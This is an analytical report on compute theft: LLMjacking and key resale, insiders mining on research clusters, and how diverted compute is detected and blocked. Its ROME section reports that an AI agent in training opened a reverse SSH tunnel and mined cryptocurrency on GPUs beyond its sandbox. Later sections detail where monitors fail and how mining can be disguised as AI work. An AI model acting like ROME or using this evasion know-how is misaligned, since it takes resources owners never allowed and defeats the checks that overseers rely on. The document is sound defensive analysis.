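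Prices had fallen further by November 2026. Google's investigators found a service called Jet Night that sold "unlimited" use of leading models for about $60 a month. In one incident, an attacker supplying the service made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Sugue reports that one victim was billed almost $1 million for model use.

No honest reseller could offer heavy users that price. If a service had, hypothetically, 1,000 subscribers paying $60 a month, it would take in $60,000, and a single $1 million bill would be nearly 17 times its monthly income. Subscribers also may not have got what they paid for. Heaton notes that Jet Night admitted to outages, which Google attributes to victims discovering the theft and cancelling their keys.

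### Thieves as customers

Some thieves use stolen API keys to run their own AI. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an automated hacking tool for sale on criminal forums.

The agents that Amazon watched ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool that companies use to test their own security. Baba Aissa (2026) explains in *Pirater pour survivre* that criminals were using it to steal keys that then powered their own agents. The thieves could use each stolen key to search for more, so they could keep searching at little cost to themselves. According to Heaton, the largest campaign worked this way. The agents that Amazon watched concentrated on AI gateways and similar tools, where one badly protected page can expose keys for several providers.

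### Is resale replacing mining?

Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, and Sysdig has called it "the new cryptomining". The victims' bills make this forecast plausible. Google's investigators saw charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. At Jet Night's prices, however, the thieves may have earned only a small part of what the victims were charged.

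There is better evidence that attackers have become more interested in AI systems. Amazon's decoys recorded a rise of about 800% in attempts against such systems in six months, according to Boero (2026) in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. Some of these attempts probably had nothing to do with resale, and the rise does not show whether mining has declined.

Mining continued through 2026. In July, *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on the gateway that Darktrace had found running a miner. The gateway was connected to Bedrock, Amazon's service for commercial language models. An intruder looking for AI access to resell would have had good reason to try it, but the activity Darktrace noticed was mining. PoeLLM was still mining in October.

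A stolen key that can only call a model can't be used for mining, and an ordinary server with no model or keys on it provides no AI access to resell. Thieves can choose between resale and mining only when they have a cloud login that can both start machines and reach models, and they may then do both. Google lists starting GPU machines among the ways LLMjackers make money.

Resale has become a large business alongside mining, but the evidence that it is replacing mining is weak. Google bases its prediction on "multiple incidents" and gives no count of mining cases over the same period. Amazon, Google and Microsoft handle disputed bills from customers whose accounts thieves have used, so they could probably work out how much of the fraudulent spending went on tokens and how much on machines. None appears to have published that breakdown.

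## Staff, students and AI agents who divert the machines they may use

Employees, contractors and students already have working logins, so unlike intruders and fraudsters, they do not have to get past the owner's defences. They also often know when the machines are idle. An owner who watches only for outsiders will miss them.

Research computers are easy to divert because they are meant for heavy use. A user submits a program to a queue and requests a number of processors and hours, and a scheduler starts the program when the processors are free. Administrators seldom read the program, and if they did, they might not be able to tell whether an unfamiliar calculation was good science. A job that keeps eight GPUs busy for three days may be training a model or mining cryptocurrency. Mining the cryptocurrency Pearl, like training a model, consists mainly of matrix multiplication.

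Administrators may know what a program is but not why someone ran it. In December 2024 an authorised user ran cryptocurrency software on a compile farm, a set of shared machines on which free-software developers build and test their programs. Van Rijn (2024), in *Compile Farm acceptable usage*, told the other users that the person was supposedly testing the software, not mining, and that the administrators were still investigating. To avoid such confusion, they were considering a ban on all cryptocurrency software, even programs that used few resources and earned nothing.

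### What insiders took and what it cost

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, funds supercomputers at American universities. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2014), a researcher used more than $150,000 worth of time on machines at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. He claimed to be running tests, but neither university had authorised any. Both universities noted that he had connected remotely and may have tried to hide his activity, for instance by reaching one machine through a mirror site in Europe.

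The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) records that an auction of the coins returned almost $820,000 to the agency, more than five times the stated value of the computer time. This was luck, because the coins had by then risen to between 80 and 100 times their original value. An owner who recovered them straight away would have got back about 6% of the loss.

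Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, hired a contractor in January 2018 to archive data and provide software support. CoinDesk's *Ex-Employee at Australian Science Agency Avoids Prison After Mining Crypto on Supercomputers* reports that he put mining code on two supercomputers in January and February. He mined about A$9,400 worth of Ethereum and Monero, according to Information Age's *CSIRO cryptocurrency miner pleads guilty*. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) puts the cost at A$76,000 or more, about eight times the value of what he mined. It lists pulsar astronomy, medical research and climate modelling among the work that lost computing time.

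A Minnesota man who mined Ethereum on his former employer's cloud account cost the company more than $45,000 and made just over $7,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). His case is borderline because he no longer had permission to use the account. The company lost about $6 for every $1 he made, a ratio that, like the other two, falls between the $3.50 in the Parks fraud and Sysdig's $53. The owners priced their computing time in different ways, so the differences among the three ratios don't mean much.

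Three employees of the Russian nuclear centre at Sarov mined cryptocurrency on unused computers, mostly at night, from May to September 2017. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) puts the damage at $17,700, or about $115 a night if they mined every night. That is very little for the use of some of Russia's most powerful supercomputers, perhaps because the machines would otherwise have been idle. If the coin was Bitcoin, the group can't have earned much either.

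In February 2014, someone used Harvard's Odyssey cluster to mine Dogecoin for a mining contest. The cluster had 14,000 processor cores, according to insideHPC's *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency* (2014). The university did not publish how long the mining lasted or how much it earned. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* quotes only a guess by a Harvard biologist who invested in the coin that many days of mining could have brought in hundreds or perhaps thousands of dollars.

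CryptoNewz's *S Korean Government Agency Director ‘Ran Crypto Mining Server at Work’* describes how a director at the Korea Food Research Institute took 12 of the institute's GPUs and built a mining server from them. He also impersonated a colleague to order more, according to The Shib Daily's *Korea Food Research Institute Employee Caught Running Crypto Mining Operation* (2024). Auditors estimated the loss at 7.86 million won, just under $6,000. That would be a fraction of the price of a single data-centre accelerator, so the GPUs were probably ordinary graphics cards.

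### How the owners found out

Several of the miners were caught because of the load they put on the machines. CSIRO noticed that its systems were running badly and called the police. CryptoNewz's *Baidu Employee Jailed for Mining Crypto on 200 Company Servers* (2020) reports that Baidu, a Chinese search company that also develops AI, noticed extra load on its servers and caught an employee mining on about 200 of them. Students had been mining on a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina, where an administrator saw machines running at full capacity although no student or researcher appeared to be using them, according to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

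Harvard's staff found the Dogecoin operation while investigating what they called "unexpected behavior", according to Softpedia. They had not been examining the code that users ran.

Other users sometimes notice misuse first, because their own jobs wait longer. In *Unauthorized Usage of HPC Resources* (2025), administrators at Universiti Malaya's Data-Intensive Computing Centre accused some users of deliberately misusing the cluster and linked this to complaints from others who could not get the resources allocated to them. The administrators did not call the misuse mining, and a researcher who books more machines than a project needs, or runs a friend's job, can cause the same complaints.

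The Sarov group used spare capacity at night, so nobody's work slowed down. They were caught because mining needs a network connection and their supercomputer was supposed to have none. When they put it online, the centre's security department received a warning, according to Fortune (2018). In South Korea, a government audit uncovered the mining server.

These cases are a biased sample, since people who mine on a small scale are less likely to get caught. Someone who used a few idle GPUs for an hour or two a night, on a cluster that already exchanges data with the internet, would cause no slowdown or complaints. Nobody can tell from the known cases how many people do this.

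### Penalties

| Case | Stated loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded researcher | Over $150,000 | Loss of access to NSF-funded supercomputers, 18 months' exclusion from federal funding, 100 hours' community service |
| Harvard user | None published | Permanent ban from the university's research computing |
| Sarov employees | $17,700 | Three years and three months in a penal colony for one, a four-year suspended sentence for another, a $7,000 fine for the third |
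| CSIRO contractor | A$76,000 or more | 15-month sentence served in the community, with 300 hours' service |
| Baidu employee | None published | Three years in jail and a fine of about $1,570 |
| Korea Food Research Institute director | About $5,900 | Dismissal; auditors also told the institute to recover the loss |

A member of the Sarov group received the longest prison term in the table, even though the group did less financial damage than the CSIRO contractor. He was convicted of illegal access to computer information, breaking the rules for operating computers and spreading a harmful program, all at a nuclear weapons laboratory. The court was probably punishing the security breach more than the lost computing time.

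No employee of an AI company appears to have been publicly accused in 2025 or 2026 of mining cryptocurrency on the company's accelerators. The closest recent insider case is Dutch. *Wind farm worker sentenced after turning turbines into a secret crypto mine* (Cluley, 2025) describes a technical manager who took only electricity, connecting three of his own mining machines to the power supply at two wind farms, and was sentenced to 120 hours of community service.

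Low returns may partly explain the lack of public cases. At mid-November's Pearl income of $0.43 an hour per H100, an engineer who mined on eight H100s for a 60-hour weekend would have made about $206, which is little reward for risking a well-paid job. Companies can also dismiss someone quietly, without involving the police, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### The ROME incident

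ROME, the model that diverted GPUs during its training, also had legitimate access to the machines it used. Its Alibaba-linked developers built it to do software work in many steps, according to their technical report, *Let It Flow*. It writes code, runs commands, reads the results and tries again. The developers started from an existing Alibaba language model and trained it further on code and on records of other models using tools.

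The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. The team selected about 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty. The model worked on each task in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it could run commands without affecting other work. It earned a reward only if the result passed every test for the task.

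Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an intruder or a mistake in the rules for outgoing traffic, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs.

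The developers then compared the times of the alerts with their training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model called tools and ran code, and its logs included the calls that led to the traffic. None of the prompts contained instructions to do this, and the tasks did not require it.

In what the team calls the most striking instance, the model opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. This encrypted connection starts from the inside, so a firewall that blocks only incoming connections lets it through, and someone at the other end can then send commands back in. Administrators use such tunnels for maintenance, and intruders use them to keep access to a machine. The team also observed cryptocurrency being mined on GPUs it had set aside for its own work.

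The team does not name the coin or give an amount, a date or the number of GPUs, and it does not explain how commands run in a sandbox reached the GPUs. In the system the team describes, GPUs generate the model's text and update the model, while the sandboxes run on separate worker machines. The team places the behaviour "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" but does not specify whether the model broke out of its sandbox or found a GPU that someone had left within reach, which are very different problems.

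An unfinished version of ROME, rather than the released one, probably did the mining. The developers refer only to "the agent", but they used what they learned from the incident to prepare data for later training.

### What press accounts added

MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, dates the training runs to late 2025. This is plausible because the technical report is from December 2025, but the team's account would also fit an earlier incident.

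The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* follows the report closely but presents the tunnel and the mining as separate incidents. The researchers leave open whether both happened in the same episode. If they did, someone outside could have used the tunnel to start the miner.

"Hijacked" also suggests a purpose, as does "secret" in the title of Particle News' *Alibaba-Affiliated AI Agent ROME Caught Diverting GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining*. The developers wrote that the mining was "quietly diverting compute", but a program running in the background is quiet even if no one means to hide it, and they describe no attempt by the model to hide the mining.

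According to Particle News, the team responded with stricter sandboxing and other restrictions. The developers' own account, however, describes a change to the training data. They sorted the problems in their logs into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within set limits, and behaviour that people could not trust or check. They then built a system that hid security traps in ordinary tasks. In one example, a model asked to edit code is nudged towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. They placed other traps in the prompts, the code the model had to work on, and the descriptions of its tools. The team paired these tasks with examples of safe solutions for the model to learn from.

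Such training can make a model less likely to open a tunnel, but a rule that blocks unapproved outgoing connections stops the tunnel regardless of what the model has learned. Elsewhere in their report, the developers describe separate network limits for each sandbox but don't make clear whether those limits were in force when the firewall raised the alarm.

### Why the agent might have mined

The developers call the tunnelling and mining "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. The two terms conflict, because an instrumental act is a means to some goal, while a side effect serves none.

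The instrumental reading draws on an old argument in AI safety. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might seek them whatever its training was meant to achieve. An agent that probes the network, opens a way out and starts earning coins looks like it is gathering resources, but ROME was rewarded for passing software tests, and coins could not help it pass them. For the instrumental reading to hold, ROME would have needed some aim beyond the task and a plan for spending the money, and the developers report neither.

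Imitation is an explanation that assumes less about the model. The team trained it on about a million code repositories and collected examples of terminal work, including system administration, from developers' forums. Public text of this kind contains many instructions for opening tunnels and, almost certainly, for installing miners. Given a command line and a GPU, the model might have produced commands that often follow in such text. Imitation explains less well why it would do so during an unrelated task.

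The reward could have made such behaviour more common by accident. If the model started a miner early in an attempt, then repaired the code as asked and passed every test, training would make the actions in that attempt more likely, including starting the miner. The team's method can give early steps less credit than later ones, but not necessarily none. With a discount of 10% a step, for example, a command ten steps before the end would still get about 35% of the full credit. The reward also did not account for the cost of GPU time. Training of this kind explains how mining could persist once it had begun, but random exploration is unlikely to have started it, because setting up a miner takes several correct commands, a pool and a payment address. The model must have got these from its earlier training or from something in the task.

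Outside intruders could have been responsible. Alibaba's cloud is a regular target for mining gangs. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking Attacks Target Alibaba ECS Instances* describes malware that tries to remove the security program supplied with these machines, and Alibaba Cloud (2026) gives its customers instructions for blocking mining worms, which spread from one machine to the next. The intruders on the AI servers described earlier also probed the internal network, mined cryptocurrency and left themselves a way back in.

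A malicious software package would explain the timing much better than an ordinary break-in, since an intruder would have no reason to run a program only while the model was using its tools. The team took tasks from more than 20,000 code repositories, and software projects often download other people's packages when someone builds them. If one of those packages contained a miner, it would start when the model installed the package. The traffic would then coincide with the model's tool calls, and the logs would show the model making the call that started the miner. The traffic would also be irregular, because the miner would run only when that task came up.

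The developers concluded from the logs that the model acted on its own initiative. If the logs contain a command that plainly starts a miner, and nothing in the task suggested it, they are right to rule out a bad package. They have not published the commands, so outsiders can't check. Particle News says the reports it drew on found no substantive public response from Alibaba.

The explanations predict different things, some of which the team could check in its existing records:

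| Evidence | Resource-seeking | Imitation | Accidental reward | Bad package or other outside cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model wrote before mining | A reason for wanting money or computing power | Little reasoning, with commands like those in public guides | Little reasoning, with mining unrelated to the task | An ordinary step, such as installing software |
| Payment address | One the model could use later | One copied from public text | Uninformative | One that belongs to a stranger, perhaps known from other attacks |
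| Change during training | More mining as the model becomes more capable | Some mining before reinforcement learning begins | More mining after successful attempts that included it | Mining tied to certain tasks, at any stage |
| A different model given the same tasks | Depends on that model's goals | Similar behaviour if its training text was similar | No mining unless its own training had rewarded it | Mining whenever it installs the same package |

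More than one of these explanations could be true. A model might copy a mining command from its training text, then repeat it because training happened to reward the attempt. If the model itself chose to mine, this combination seems the most likely explanation, because it requires no goal beyond passing the tests. A malicious software package is also a serious possibility, and the easiest way to check for one would be to rerun the same tasks with a different model on an isolated machine.

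## How diverted compute is detected

Alibaba's first sign of ROME's mining came from a firewall, and Clemson's came from machines that were busy when nobody seemed to be using them. Other owners have learned of a theft from a bill. Owners can see an effect of the diversion in these signals, such as money spent, data sent or power drawn, but can rarely tell who authorised it. Authorised mining leaves the same traces as theft, so after any alarm someone still has to find out who started the job and whether they were allowed to.

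### Bills and account records

The bill for a stolen account includes charges for whatever the thief does with it, even buying tokens from a language model, which leaves no trace on the victim's own machines. But bills arrive late, and AWS says organisations often discover mining only after it has cost them money or disrupted their work. It advises customers to set alarms for unusual processor, network or GPU use.

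Spending alarms work best when the theft is large compared with the usual bill. Sixty-four H100s at $7 an hour each cost $10,752 a day, which a small company would notice. A company that already rents 1,000 H100s at that price spends $168,000 a day, so eight more add 0.8%. A spending alarm may never go off if the thief uses machines that the owner has bought or committed to in advance.

Cloud account records can reveal a theft before the charges build up, because they show each request to start a machine. Microsoft found that thieves who get into an account create large numbers of machines and prefer types that mine cryptocurrency faster, so a sudden request for many fast machines is a warning sign. GuardDuty, Amazon's threat-detection service, searches customers' account records for suspicious requests.

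Some alerts rely on thieves being careless. Microsoft's *Alerts for Azure VM extensions* includes a warning for attempts to install GPU software on machines that have no GPU, which can happen when a thief runs the same installation on every machine in an account. An honest customer could make the same mistake, and Microsoft rates the alert as medium severity.

### Traffic to mining pools

A miner in a pool has to fetch work from the pool and send back shares. When Basu mined Pearl on several rented cards, the pool accepted 10,683 shares in about eight hours, or one every 2.7 seconds. GuardDuty looks for this kind of contact in records of network connections and in DNS queries, which turn a website's name into an internet address.

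Lists of known pools don't cover new or private ones, or relays that pass traffic on to a pool. They also produce false alarms, since a machine can look up a cryptocurrency site's address without mining. According to AWS's *Why did I receive a GuardDuty CryptoCurrency:EC2/BitcoinTool.B!DNS finding type*, customers who work with blockchains may expect this alert and should set a rule to suppress it. A rule that covers too many machines would also suppress alerts about real theft.

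Most mining pools now offer encryption, which prevents a network monitor from reading the messages. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to recognise mining from the size and timing of encrypted packets, the small pieces in which data travels. More than half of the mining packets they recorded were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. They trained a classifier on traffic from seven coins, including Bitcoin, Monero and Conflux but not Pearl.

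When the classifier flags a connection, the system sends the address at the other end the kind of request a miner would send and checks whether it replies as a mining pool would. Of 149 known pool addresses, 147 replied. The other two served miners that run inside web pages and seemed to ignore clients without a registered key.

In laboratory tests, the classifier found about 99% of the mining samples. In six hours of traffic from a campus network, it found 132 of 150 mining connections, or 88%. The researchers could count the connections it missed because they knew the addresses of all the pools. They did not test the system on miners who disguise their traffic.

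*Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out another weakness of network detectors. A pool can change how it communicates with miners much more easily than a coin's developers can change its mining function, so a detector that recognises the function should be harder to evade. This is a good reason to study what a Monero miner does on the processor, though doing so helps less in detecting Pearl mining.

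### Programs and memory on the server

Google's VM Threat Detection looks for mining programs in the memory of virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud customers rent. It compares fingerprints of the memory with those of known miners and searches for patterns such as the fixed numbers that a mining function uses. The service runs in the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical server among virtual machines. Customers therefore don't have to install anything, and malicious software inside a virtual machine cannot easily interfere with the scan.

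According to Google Cloud, the service scans each machine when the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that. At mid-November's rate, an intruder who started mining Pearl on eight H100s just after a scan would have earned about $1.72 by the next one. Earning so little would make most break-ins pointless, if the scan recognised the miner and the owner stopped it immediately.

The scan doesn't work on machines with Arm processors, and it has limited coverage of Windows miners. Google lists program names, CPU use and measurements from the CPU among the scan's inputs, but no GPU readings. The scan could still recognise a GPU miner, because part of the program runs on the CPU. However, a newly written miner might not match any known fingerprint or pattern.

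Amazon's equivalent, Runtime Monitoring, uses a small program inside the customer's machine. AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* describes alerts based on what the operating system records, such as a machine or container contacting an address linked to cryptocurrency. Customers have to turn it on, and an intruder with full control of the machine may be able to interfere with the program. AWS says that thorough protection can cut detection time from days or weeks to minutes. Neither Amazon nor Google gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate in these descriptions.

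In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested an experimental system that identifies miners from their system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or give up its turn on the processor. They ran 123 real mining programs on virtual machines alongside ordinary web servers and databases. One group of models decided whether a machine was suspicious, and another examined its individual programs.

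The two stages had average F1 scores of 96% and 92%. F1 combines the share of miners that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The system's score stayed at about 98% when miners used from 12.5% to 75% of the CPU, while the score of a rival method based on CPU use fell to 33% at the lower end of that range.

These scores probably overstate how well the system would recognise a new miner. The researchers trained their models on the early part of each recording and tested them on the end of the same recordings, so the programs in the test data were also in the training data. One malware family accounted for 100 of the 123 samples, and the samples mined on CPUs, not GPUs.

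The system's overhead also depends on the workload. The researchers advertise an overhead of 0.06% of CPU time, but they measured that on an almost idle machine. When they tested the system on busy web servers and databases, CPU use rose by an average of 11%.

### GPU utilisation, memory and power

A GPU reports its utilization, memory use, power draw and temperature. Collecting these readings requires little storage. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) draws on a month of readings, taken every second, from 756 GPUs in an academic cluster. The compressed records took up 20 to 100 megabytes per server per day.

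The operators of that cluster can also match each reading to the scheduler's record of whose job was running, which makes theft much easier to detect. A busy GPU is normal during a booked job, but one running at full power with no job assigned needs an explanation. Matching won't reveal that an authorised user is mining during a booked job, although it does identify the user to ask. Some miners limit their load or hide it from the owner's readings, as Wiz reported of ShadowRay 2.0.

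Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much these readings reveal about a GPU's work, to help regulators find out whether a GPU is training an AI model. Their classifier used nine readings taken once a second. They collected data from 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. The runs included training, inference (using a trained model), scientific computing and video rendering, and 36 were cryptocurrency mining.

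The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, based on 30-second samples. It wrongly identified 3.06% of the non-training samples as training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier against an opponent who adapts. Over five rounds, they disguised training as other work, including mining, and retrained the classifier on the disguises. When they left one type of disguise out of the retraining, the classifier was right 95.2% of the time on average. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

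Rahman and Tajdari's classifier can't identify mining specifically, because it puts mining in the same category as inference, scientific computing and idle GPUs. The owner of a cluster used only for training could investigate every job that the classifier doesn't recognize as training, but it missed 1.1% of training samples. If it had the same error rate on whole jobs, 10,000 honest training jobs a day would produce 110 false alarms. The experiment also tested attempts to disguise training, so it doesn't show how well a thief could disguise mining.

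Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) report in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* that GPU readings clearly separate mining from training. They recorded six kinds of work on Nvidia L40S GPUs for five minutes each. For mining, they ran a stand-in instead of a real miner, and it used the same matrix-multiplication code as their training workload.

During the supposed mining, the GPU drew 87 watts, compared with 349 watts during training, and its utilisation counter read 0%. Benda and colleagues interpret this as mining that the counter failed to register. But the GPU was only 5.4°C warmer than when idle, so it was probably doing very little arithmetic. If so, they distinguished training from a nearly idle GPU rather than from mining. They give no figure for how accurately their method distinguishes the workloads.

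In earlier runs of their experiment on shared GPUs, other users' jobs made an idle GPU appear 99% busy, so anyone who monitors shared GPUs could blame the wrong person.

### Low-level performance counters

Processors also count internal events, such as instructions completed and reads from memory. Software can use these counts to distinguish programs that all keep a chip fully busy. Intel's Threat Detection Technology uses such counters in Intel processors, and Microsoft added it to its Defender for Endpoint security software to improve detection of cryptojacking.

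Detailed counting can greatly slow programs running on GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari report that one profiling tool adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a program's running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. An administrator could use it for a few minutes on a suspicious job, but not on every job.

Someone who controls a server may also be able to falsify the readings. A cloud provider that controls the hypervisor is better placed to get reliable readings than the owner of a server on which an intruder has full administrator rights. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, warn that current GPUs provide few measurements that an outsider can trust, and propose inferring a GPU's activity from timing and memory tests instead.

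Researchers also have little realistic data for testing detectors. *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026) notes that no public dataset of cryptojacking in clouds seems to exist, so it compares six methods on two substitutes. One of these, NSL-KDD, comes from network traffic simulated in 1998, a decade before Bitcoin. A high score on such data is poor evidence that a detector would catch a miner today.

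### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms, because mining is rare. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a day and five of them are mining. A detector that catches 99% of mining jobs and wrongly flags 1% of other jobs will usually catch all five, but it will also flag about 100 legitimate jobs. Only five of the 105 alarms will be real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, checking one day's alarms will take staff about 26 hours.

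Overall accuracy hides this problem. A useless detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.95% of the jobs.

A second signal can help. The table adds a detector that catches 90% of miners and also wrongly flags 1% of honest jobs.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Miners caught per day, out of 5 | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 4.95 | 100 | 5% |
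| Both detectors agree, with independent errors | 4.46 | 1 | 82% |
| Both agree, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 4.46 | 50 | 8% |
| Either detector is enough | 5.00 | 199 | 2% |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, raising an alarm only when both are triggered removes 99% of the false alarms and misses only one extra miner every two days. Most of this benefit disappears if the detectors tend to make the same errors. Combining GPU utilisation with power draw works poorly because a legitimate training job raises both. It works better to combine power draw with contact with a mining pool, since training doesn't require a pool.

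The campus experiment by Shi and colleagues shows the same effect with real traffic. At its more sensitive setting, their classifier wrongly flagged 3.85% of the 27,924 ordinary connections, or about 1,075. It also caught 132 mining connections, so 11% of its roughly 1,200 alarms were real. Contacting the suspected pools removed every false alarm without losing any of the 132. The two checks work well together because a harmless service may happen to send packets of similar sizes but won't reply like a mining pool.

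This result came from traffic in which mining was about ten times as common as in the 10,000-job example. The extra check also can't catch the 18 mining connections the classifier missed, because the system contacts only addresses the classifier flagged.

Requiring more evidence can leave miners running. Before stopping a suspicious program, CryptoGuard looks for supporting evidence, such as an entry in the system's scheduler that would restart the program. Park and colleagues found that 40 of their 123 miners used the scheduler this way. If CryptoGuard had accepted only that evidence, it would have left the other 83 running.

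### How Pearl changes detection

Since Pearl mining is itself matrix multiplication, the type of arithmetic no longer shows whether a GPU on an AI cluster is mining. Basu recorded GPU readings while mining on an Nvidia RTX 3090 and an AMD MI300X, and compared them with the readings expected during large language model inference.

| Reading | Pearl mining, measured | Language-model inference, expected |
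|---|---|---|
| Compute utilisation | 95–100% | Periodic drops |
| GPU memory in use | 2.7–3.7 GB | 16–40 GB |
| Memory bandwidth in use | Under 30% | 60–80% |

Memory use is probably the most helpful of these readings. A job that keeps an 80-gigabyte H100 fully busy for days while using less than 4 gigabytes of its memory is unusual, because people generally choose that card for large models. A small model could also use that little memory, though, and Basu did not measure inference for comparison.

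Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its memory, is a less reliable clue than Basu suggests. A model serving one person reads all its weights to produce each token but does little arithmetic with each weight, so memory bandwidth limits its speed. When it serves many people at once, it uses each weight for all of them, and arithmetic can become the limit. Basu's comparison assumes matrices of the size used to serve many people at once, which is when inference looks most like mining.

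Training, which Basu does not compare with mining, is harder to distinguish from it because training can also keep a GPU almost fully busy for days. Training a large model takes far more memory than mining. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 gigabytes for a billion parameters, before counting the data being processed. But a model with 100 million parameters needs only 1.6 gigabytes, and adding the data could bring the total into the range a miner uses.

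Basu suggests that rental platforms could also recognise mining by continuous heavy use with little data going in or out. Training, by contrast, has to load examples and usually saves copies of the model, and large jobs also exchange results between GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier identified at least 99.6% of disguised multi-GPU training, partly because of this exchange. Eight GPUs that run at full speed without communicating are therefore unlikely to be training one large model, but they could be training eight small ones or running a scientific calculation.

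The profile should therefore distinguish Pearl mining from training a large model or running one for a few users. It is much less useful for distinguishing mining from small training jobs and other work dominated by matrix multiplication. Basu measured only two types of GPU and did not report a false-alarm rate. Nobody appears to have published a test of a classifier on Pearl.

Searching for the miner's software still works when the program is known, but general patterns are less useful for detecting Pearl mining. Pearl's hash function, BLAKE3, also appears in ordinary software, and Basu's own miner ran on PyTorch, a standard library for AI programs. An alarm based on either would flag many honest users.

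Pearl's design also lets a miner do useful AI work while mining. If an employee added mining to a model that the company was already running, the GPU readings would look like those of an AI service. The connection to the mining pool would be one of the few remaining signs. Shi and colleagues designed their pool check so that administrators can add new coins, but someone would first have to add Pearl's protocol and test it.

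### Privacy and encrypted computing

The most revealing checks also give the provider the most access to a customer's data. Google's scan reads the contents of a machine's memory, which can include passwords, private documents and model weights. Google says that automated systems process this data, that the service analyses only what it needs to detect threats, and that the scan runs in the machine's own region.

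Google first offered its scan for cryptomining as an opt-in service, according to Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. It now turns the scan on automatically for customers of its Premium security tier, who can turn it off.

Confidential computing encrypts a machine's memory so that even the cloud provider can't read it. This is useful to a hospital or bank that doesn't want to trust the provider with its data, but it also stops Google's scan from working. A miner on such a machine could still show up in the bill, the network traffic or the power readings.

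GPU readings are less intrusive than memory scans. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't need the program's code, the model's weights or the training data. Physical measurements can still reveal confidential information. Rahman and Tajdari cite experiments, published in 2022, in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Readings taken once a second contain much less detail, but a competitor could still use them to learn when a company was training a model and on how many GPUs.

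Network monitoring can detect mining without reading messages. Shi and colleagues' classifier uses only addresses, port numbers, the type of connection, and the times and lengths of packets. This still records who contacted whom, which on a university network includes everyone's private browsing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't distinguish mining for research from mining for profit.

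False alarms affect privacy as well as staff time. A provider that inspected memory after every alarm would mostly be reading honest customers' data. It can protect most of these customers by first checking bills, connections and GPU readings, and reading memory only when several of these point to mining and the customer's contract allows it.

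## Access limits and identity checks at data centres and cloud providers

Monitoring catches thieves only after they have started using the hardware. Owners can keep many of them out by limiting who can reach a machine, and can reduce the damage from the rest by limiting what each login can do or spend. Most of these limits slow honest users down or cost them money, which helps explain why so many owners leave them off.

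### Logins and private networks

A password would have stopped most of the break-ins at Ray clusters and ComfyUI servers, and logging in takes honest users only a few seconds. But login software can have flaws. The Kestra intruder probably got past a login, and the LiteLLM intruder may have too.

In guidance accompanying its August account of those cases, Microsoft (2026) therefore recommends that AI gateways require a login for every page and programming interface and block direct internet access to their management pages. If those pages are on a private network, outsiders can't reach the login page, so a flaw in the login page matters less. Staff have to connect to the private network first, which is a small burden for a company but a larger one for someone renting a single GPU for an afternoon.

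Microsoft doesn't say how many break-ins these measures prevent, but a ComfyUI server on a private network would not have been among the 624 that responded to the attacker's scan.

### Outgoing connections

Mining software has to contact a pool, and a program that steals keys has to send them somewhere. Microsoft advises blocking all outgoing connections except those to approved destinations, such as the company's model providers. This would have cut off the miners on the LiteLLM and Kestra servers, and ROME's tunnel and mining traffic.

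Blocking only unusual connections is weaker than allowing only approved ones. The Kestra miner, for example, reached its pool through the port that ordinary encrypted web pages use. Approving a popular site, however, also lets in anything strangers post there. Many companies would approve GitHub, where PoeLLM's machines read their poem, but the machines would still have been unable to reach the operator's server.

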